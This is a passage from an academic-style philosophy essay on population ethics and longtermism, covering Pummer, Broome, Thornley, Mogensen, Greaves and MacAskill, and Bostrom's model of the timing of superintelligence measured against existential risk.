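Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, tries to keep the asymmetry and still condemn most choices like Hiroko's. He makes claims about which acts are wrong, but not about which outcomes are better. His view depends on a distinction between requiring reasons, which can make it wrong not to do something, and permitting reasons, which can only make an otherwise wrong act permissible. If you could stop a boulder from killing a stranger only by losing your legs, the stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to help, and the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to.

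Pummer holds that the suffering in a possible life gives a requiring reason against creating it, even if the life is good on the whole, because the person could object to the suffering. Happiness gives no requiring reason to create anyone, since a person who never exists has no complaint. But it does give a permitting reason, and without that reason it would be wrong to create anyone who would suffer at all. The permitting reason is comparative, so happiness supports creating one person rather than another only if the first would have more of it.

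On his view, an act is wrong if the requiring reasons on balance favour some alternative and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to make up for this. Suppose Amy and Bobby would each have sixty years of happiness, but Amy would also have six months of suffering and Bobby would have none. If the only alternative is to create no one, Amy's happiness makes it permissible to create her. If you could create Bobby instead, her suffering counts against creating her, and her happiness no longer helps because Bobby would have just as much. It is then wrong to create Amy, but it would not be wrong to create no one.

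This is the kind of explanation that Boonin's argument requires. If the blind child would suffer more than the sighted child and be no happier, Hiroko may have the blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than the sighted child, but she may not have the blind child rather than the sighted one.

The explanation fails if the two lives differ only in happiness. Suppose Amy would have forty happy years and Bobby sixty, and neither would suffer. Pummer concludes that you may create either. He argues that we cannot trust the contrary intuition, because it is very hard to imagine a life without even boredom or disappointment. Even if he is right, this argument does not cover a case in which each would also suffer for six months. Because the suffering is equal, his account so far permits creating Amy, which he agrees seems wrong.

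He therefore adds a principle he calls silencing. To the extent that a person's happiness supports creating her over some alternative, it weakens the reason her suffering gives against creating her. Bobby's additional twenty years weaken the reason against creating him, while Amy has no additional happiness to do the same for her, so the balance now favours Bobby. Pummer also has a separate argument for silencing. If pressing a button would save a stranger from a broken toe and also create Amy, with sixty happy years and six months of suffering, he thinks you should press it. Without silencing, her six months of suffering would outweigh the broken toe. He leaves open exactly how silencing works, which matters because longer lives usually contain more suffering. If Amy would suffer for six months in forty years and Bobby for nine months in sixty, creating Amy is wrong only if Bobby's additional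 happiness silences more than three months of his suffering.

Silencing also gives odd results when lives contain very little suffering. Suppose Amy and Bobby would each suffer for a single day, and Bobby would again have twenty more happy years. At most, silencing removes the reason against creating Bobby, and the remaining reason against creating Amy is only as strong as the reason to prevent one day of suffering. Saving a stranger from a broken toe could outweigh it, even though the choice is between creating someone with forty good years and someone else with sixty.

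Pummer's rule also seems to make every option wrong in the case of Tom, Dick and Harry. He accepts a requiring reason to give a person you create more happiness rather than less, since otherwise it would be permissible to create Amy with forty happy years when you could have given her sixty. But given that reason, each of the three outcomes loses to one of the others. He suggests several repairs, such as allowing the option that loses by the least, but doesn't choose between them.

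Real policies usually pose less of a problem for his view. People who are worse off because of climate change will probably suffer more, not just enjoy less, so his view condemns carrying on as usual in many realistic versions of the choice. It gives much weaker support to a policy that would make already comfortable future lives richer.

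## What the problem means for reducing existential risk

Longtermists, who give the far future great weight in deciding what to do now, aim both to conserve resources and to prevent human extinction. The first affects how well people live in later centuries, and the second affects whether anyone lives then at all. Q supports conserving resources, since it implies that a policy under which 100 billion people live at a welfare level of 60 is better than one under which a different 100 billion live at 40. But Q does not apply if the alternative to 100 billion people at 60 is that nobody lives. On the total view, the absence of those people is a loss of 6,000 billion points of welfare. On a view that is neutral about adding people, their absence is no loss, and extinction is bad only for other reasons, such as the deaths of the people it kills.

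Existential risks include both extinction and permanent, drastic losses that humanity survives, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. Preventing such a dictatorship is mostly a way of making future lives better, so someone who sees no reason to create happy people can still have a reason to prevent it.

### From better lives to additional lives

The philosopher John Broome's argument against neutrality connects the two aims. Suppose neutrality means that the world is exactly as good with an additional happy person as without her. Then adding Amy at a welfare level of 1 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding Bobby at 100. It follows that adding Amy is exactly as good as adding Bobby. But Q implies that adding Bobby is better, because each option adds one person and Bobby's life is far better.

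Anyone who accepts Q must therefore give up this kind of neutrality for Amy, Bobby or both, but the argument doesn't show which. On the total view, adding either person improves the world. With a critical level of 100, adding Bobby leaves the world as good as before and adding Amy makes it worse. A future full of people at 60 would then be worse than an empty one. To argue from Q that losing future generations would be bad, one must also show that their lives would be good enough to improve the world.

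A defender of neutrality can reply that "neutral" means not comparable. Someone might think neither a career in law nor one in music is better for her, and still think so after the law firm offers another $500 a year. If the careers had been exactly as good as each other, the $500 would have made law better. Similarly, adding Bobby can be better than adding Amy even if neither is better than, worse than or exactly as good as adding nobody.

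Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, discusses critical-range views, which make this idea precise. On these views, one population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high on every critical level in a range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 120. Adding Amy increases the value by 1 point on the lowest level and reduces it by 119 on the highest, so adding her is not comparable with adding nobody. The same is true of Bobby, who adds 100 points on the lowest level and subtracts 20 on the highest. But adding Bobby gives a value 99 points higher than adding Amy does on every level.

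This blocks Broome's argument, but it has an awkward consequence for extinction. Suppose extinction would take 40 points from each of the eight billion people now alive, or 320 billion in total, and would prevent 100 billion future lives at 60 points each. On the lowest critical level, survival is better by 6,320 billion points. On the highest, each future life counts as −60, and survival is worse by 5,680 billion. Survival is therefore not better than extinction, even though extinction kills everyone and the future lives would have been good. Adding people was supposed to make no difference, but here it cancels the definite loss that extinction would cause to people now alive.

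Broome called this sort of neutrality greedy, and Thornley proves a more extreme result about critical-range views. The result covers any population of wonderful lives and any population of awful ones. Either adding enough lives with some good and nothing bad in them stops the wonderful population from being better, or adding enough lives with some bad and nothing good in them stops the awful population from being worse. A defender could lower the top of the range to 20, which makes survival better than extinction in the example. But adding Bobby then clearly improves the world, which neutrality was meant to rule out.

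Elliott Thornley, who wrote that thesis, also posted *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* online under his initials (EJT, 2024). It presents an argument by his colleague Tomi Francis that does not rely on Q. In Francis's example, a hundred people already exist and ten billion others might.

| Outcome | 100 existing people | 10 billion additional people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | never exist |
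| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because every existing person gains and the newcomers have good lives. C seems better than B, because a hundred people each lose one point while ten billion each gain 59. If so, C is better than A, and C differs from A only in having ten billion additional happy people.

Someone who holds a critical-range view can deny that B is better than A, since the newcomers may cancel the gain to the hundred. Another reply is that B is better than A only when C is unavailable. In a comment on Thornley's post, MichaelStJules suggests first ruling out any option that is worse than another containing the same people. This removes B and leaves A and C, which are equally good for the hundred people who exist anyway. Thornley doubts that the availability of C could stop B from being better than A, given that the newcomers in B live as well as everyone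 else. The reply is easier to believe as a claim about which option we may choose than about which outcome is better.

### Raising the average

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form of axiological longtermism. They claim that in the most important decisions we face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to start about a century from now. One of the smaller futures they consider has ten billion people living in each century for a million years, or 100 trillion lives in total.

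Greaves and MacAskill's main calculation assumes the total view, which makes extinction an immense loss. But they also have an argument for people who doubt that additional lives make the world better. As Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, this argument concerns improving the expected well-being of future people, given that there will be a great many of them. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill describe this as raising average well-being without much change in the size of the population.

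Suppose a million dollars buys a one-in-a-million chance of raising each of 100 trillion lives by one point. The expected gain is 100 million points. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so the same money would save 250 lives, worth 15,000 points if each death prevented is worth 60. The odds are invented, but the comparison shows how a large population can make up for a small chance of success. Because the first option would change who is born, we need Q or a similar principle to count the result as better. We also have to accept that a tiny chance of an enormous gain is worth its full expected value, an assumption that Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge may be essential to their case.

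Deontic longtermism requires a further step, because we are not always obliged to do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill argued that when enough is at stake, rights and personal prerogatives become insignificant by comparison. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle and rejects it. He borrows a case from Scanlon in which Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, it may be better if the match continues. Yet it seems permissible, and probably obligatory, to rescue Jones however many people are watching.

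Longtermists can answer that an hour of football is trivial, whereas they hope to give people much better lives. Mogensen agrees that the football example is not the main issue, and he bases his main objection on Hiroko's choice. He finds it plausible that waiting would be better but is not required. If so, choosing the better of two outcomes in which different people would exist may be optional in general, including when those people would live in the far future.

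Hiroko's choice affects only one life, so a longtermist could say the stakes are too low for the comparison to work. Mogensen therefore imagines her facing the same choice repeatedly. If she may have the blind child once, he argues, she may do so every time, and may decide this in advance. Suppose each choice makes the outcome worse by 20 points. After a million choices the difference is 20 million points, and it can grow without limit. On this argument, she is not obliged to choose the better outcome, however high the stakes.

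Even if each choice is permissible on its own, making all of them may not be. You may be free to turn down any particular charity appeal and still do wrong if you turn down every appeal for the rest of your life. Mogensen could reply that the people whom charities help already exist and have claims on us, while the sighted children do not. But he and the longtermist disagree partly about whether possible people's welfare can give us obligations without such claims.

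He also has an argument that does not rely on repetition. The intuition that Hiroko should wait may depend on blindness leaving a person below what we regard as normal. Few people think a woman must delay conception to have a child with unusually sharp senses. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so raising their average welfare would mostly mean replacing people who live well with people who live even better. The argument therefore weakens the case for a duty to make a prosperous future more prosperous. It does much less to weaken the case for preventing a permanent dictatorship, which could leave people far worse off than we consider acceptable.

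Mogensen proposes the Non-Requiring View to explain why the better outcome might be optional. On this view, the goodness of a possible life gives a reason that can justify creating it, and the reason is stronger the better the life would be, but this reason can never make it wrong not to create that life. Like Pummer's view, this separates reasons that permit from reasons that require. Axiological longtermism could then be true while deontic longtermism is false.

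Mogensen directs his argument at attempts to raise average welfare, so applying it to extinction is an inference, though a short one. If good lives never give a requiring reason, the happiness of future generations cannot make it wrong to let humanity die out. Mogensen does discuss whether we may let humanity continue, given that some future people will almost certainly have lives that are not worth living. He considers a version of his view on which we have a requiring reason not to create such lives, and argues that the good lives of other people can justify allowing them.

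The inference relies on the intuition that a couple are free not to have a child. But when one couple decide against it, the rest of humanity carries on, and it is less clear that everyone together has the same freedom. The view may also permit large sacrifices for future people, even though it would not require them. Mogensen thinks the value of a happy life can justify a couple in having a child who burdens their existing children. If this kind of reason grows stronger with the number of good lives, 100 trillion of them might justify imposing heavy burdens on people alive today.

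### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley's own main argument is against every view on which we may create happy people but don't have to, when nothing else is at stake. He starts with a choice between creating Amy at welfare level 1 and Bobby at welfare level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views permit only creating Bobby. Against narrow views, he then adds a third option of creating both Amy and Bobby, each at level 10.

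| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists |
| 2 | never exists | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may do so even though creating both would be better for Amy, give Bobby a good life and make the two equally well off. If creating both is permissible, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 just to add a mediocre life. If neither is permissible, we must create Bobby alone. But creating Amy alone was permissible before we could create both, so adding an option that we must not take has made another option wrong.

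EJT compares this to an anecdote in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waiter tells him there is also cherry.

MichaelStJules replies that the pie story is odd because Morgenbesser has no reason to change his mind, whereas someone with a person-affecting view can have one. If we create Amy alone when we could have created both, she can complain that she might have had 10 instead of 1. If we create both, Bobby can complain that he might have had 100. If we create Bobby alone, nobody who exists has a complaint. When creating both isn't an option, Amy has no complaint either, so it makes sense that removing that option would make creating her permissible again. This seems a good explanation of the change, and it doesn't rely on anyone complaining that they would rather not have existed. But it doesn't make the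 original verdict more plausible, since a narrow view still permits creating a life at 1 in place of a life at 100.

Wide views avoid that verdict, but Thornley objects to how they handle choices made in sequence. Suppose you first decide whether to create Amy at 1 and, once that decision is final, decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Each decision seems optional by itself, but if you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if you had wrongly chosen Amy over Bobby.

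Thornley imagines two levers, one that creates Amy when pulled and one that prevents Bobby from existing. If the levers are tied together, you can only pull both or neither, and a wide view forbids pulling both. If the view permits pulling both when the levers are separate, then whether you act wrongly depends on whether they are tied together, even though tying them doesn't change how Amy or Bobby would fare.

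If pulling both is instead always wrong, then what you may do now depends on what you did in the past. A friend who once declined to have a very happy child might be forbidden to have a slightly less happy one years later, even if that child's life would be wonderful. The only way to avoid both kinds of dependence is to say that preventing Bobby's existence is wrong whatever happened with Amy, which amounts to a duty to create him.

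MichaelStJules accepts that past choices matter and denies that this is a problem. On this view, before you touch either lever, you should reject any plan that creates only Amy, because you could create only Bobby instead. Once Amy exists, that is no longer possible, so you may decline to create Bobby. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, argues that someone who creates only Amy, when creating only Bobby would have been just as easy, is at fault for carelessly ignoring the interests of possible people.

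Thornley asks why you should commit yourself to a plan. The commitment is not better for Amy, and if it is better for Bobby, it is hard to explain why we need not create him when Amy is not involved. MichaelStJules answers that the plan is better for people in the wide sense, without being better for either of them. This answer is consistent, but it makes the view less attractive to anyone who wanted each wrong to have a victim. It is not strange in itself for obligations to depend on the past, since a promise made yesterday can settle what you must do today. But a promise gives someone a claim, and Bobby has none if he never exists.

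If the dilemma succeeds, we have a duty to create happy people when all else is equal, and the happiness of future generations gives us a reason to prevent extinction. The argument does not determine how strong that reason is. Preventing extinction takes money and effort that could help people now, so all else is not equal, and modest sacrifices might outweigh a weak duty to create happy people. Longtermists also need the reason to grow stronger with the number of lives at stake.

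### The interests of people now alive

Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, which is bad on any person-affecting view. Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the deaths of present citizens, already justifies much more spending on prevention. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by a tenth of a percentage point prevents eight million deaths in expectation. Saving that many lives with bednets, at $4,000 each, would cost about $32 billion.

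This reason is strong, but it doesn't give extinction the special importance that longtermists attach to it. The 100 trillion people in Greaves and MacAskill's example outnumber those now alive by 12,500 to one. If only present people count, a catastrophe that kills all eight billion is only slightly worse than one that kills 99% of them, because it kills another 80 million. Parfit thought the difference between these two catastrophes was much greater than the difference between the lesser one and peace, because survivors of the lesser one could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

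People now alive might also have much more to gain than an ordinary lifespan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could extend their lives. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

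A higher life expectancy does not by itself make a gamble acceptable. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy averages 56 years, but everyone almost certainly dies at once, and many people would prefer the 40 years they can expect without the gamble. Bostrom's later models can count additional years as worth less, and they include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, and it is often zero when the risk is low. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adopts the person-affecting perspective as one way to examine the question and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

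The choice between these perspectives greatly affects how long it is worth waiting. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of them. If only people now alive count, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of universal death by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. If 100 trillion future lives count equally, a reduction of less than one in a million is enough.
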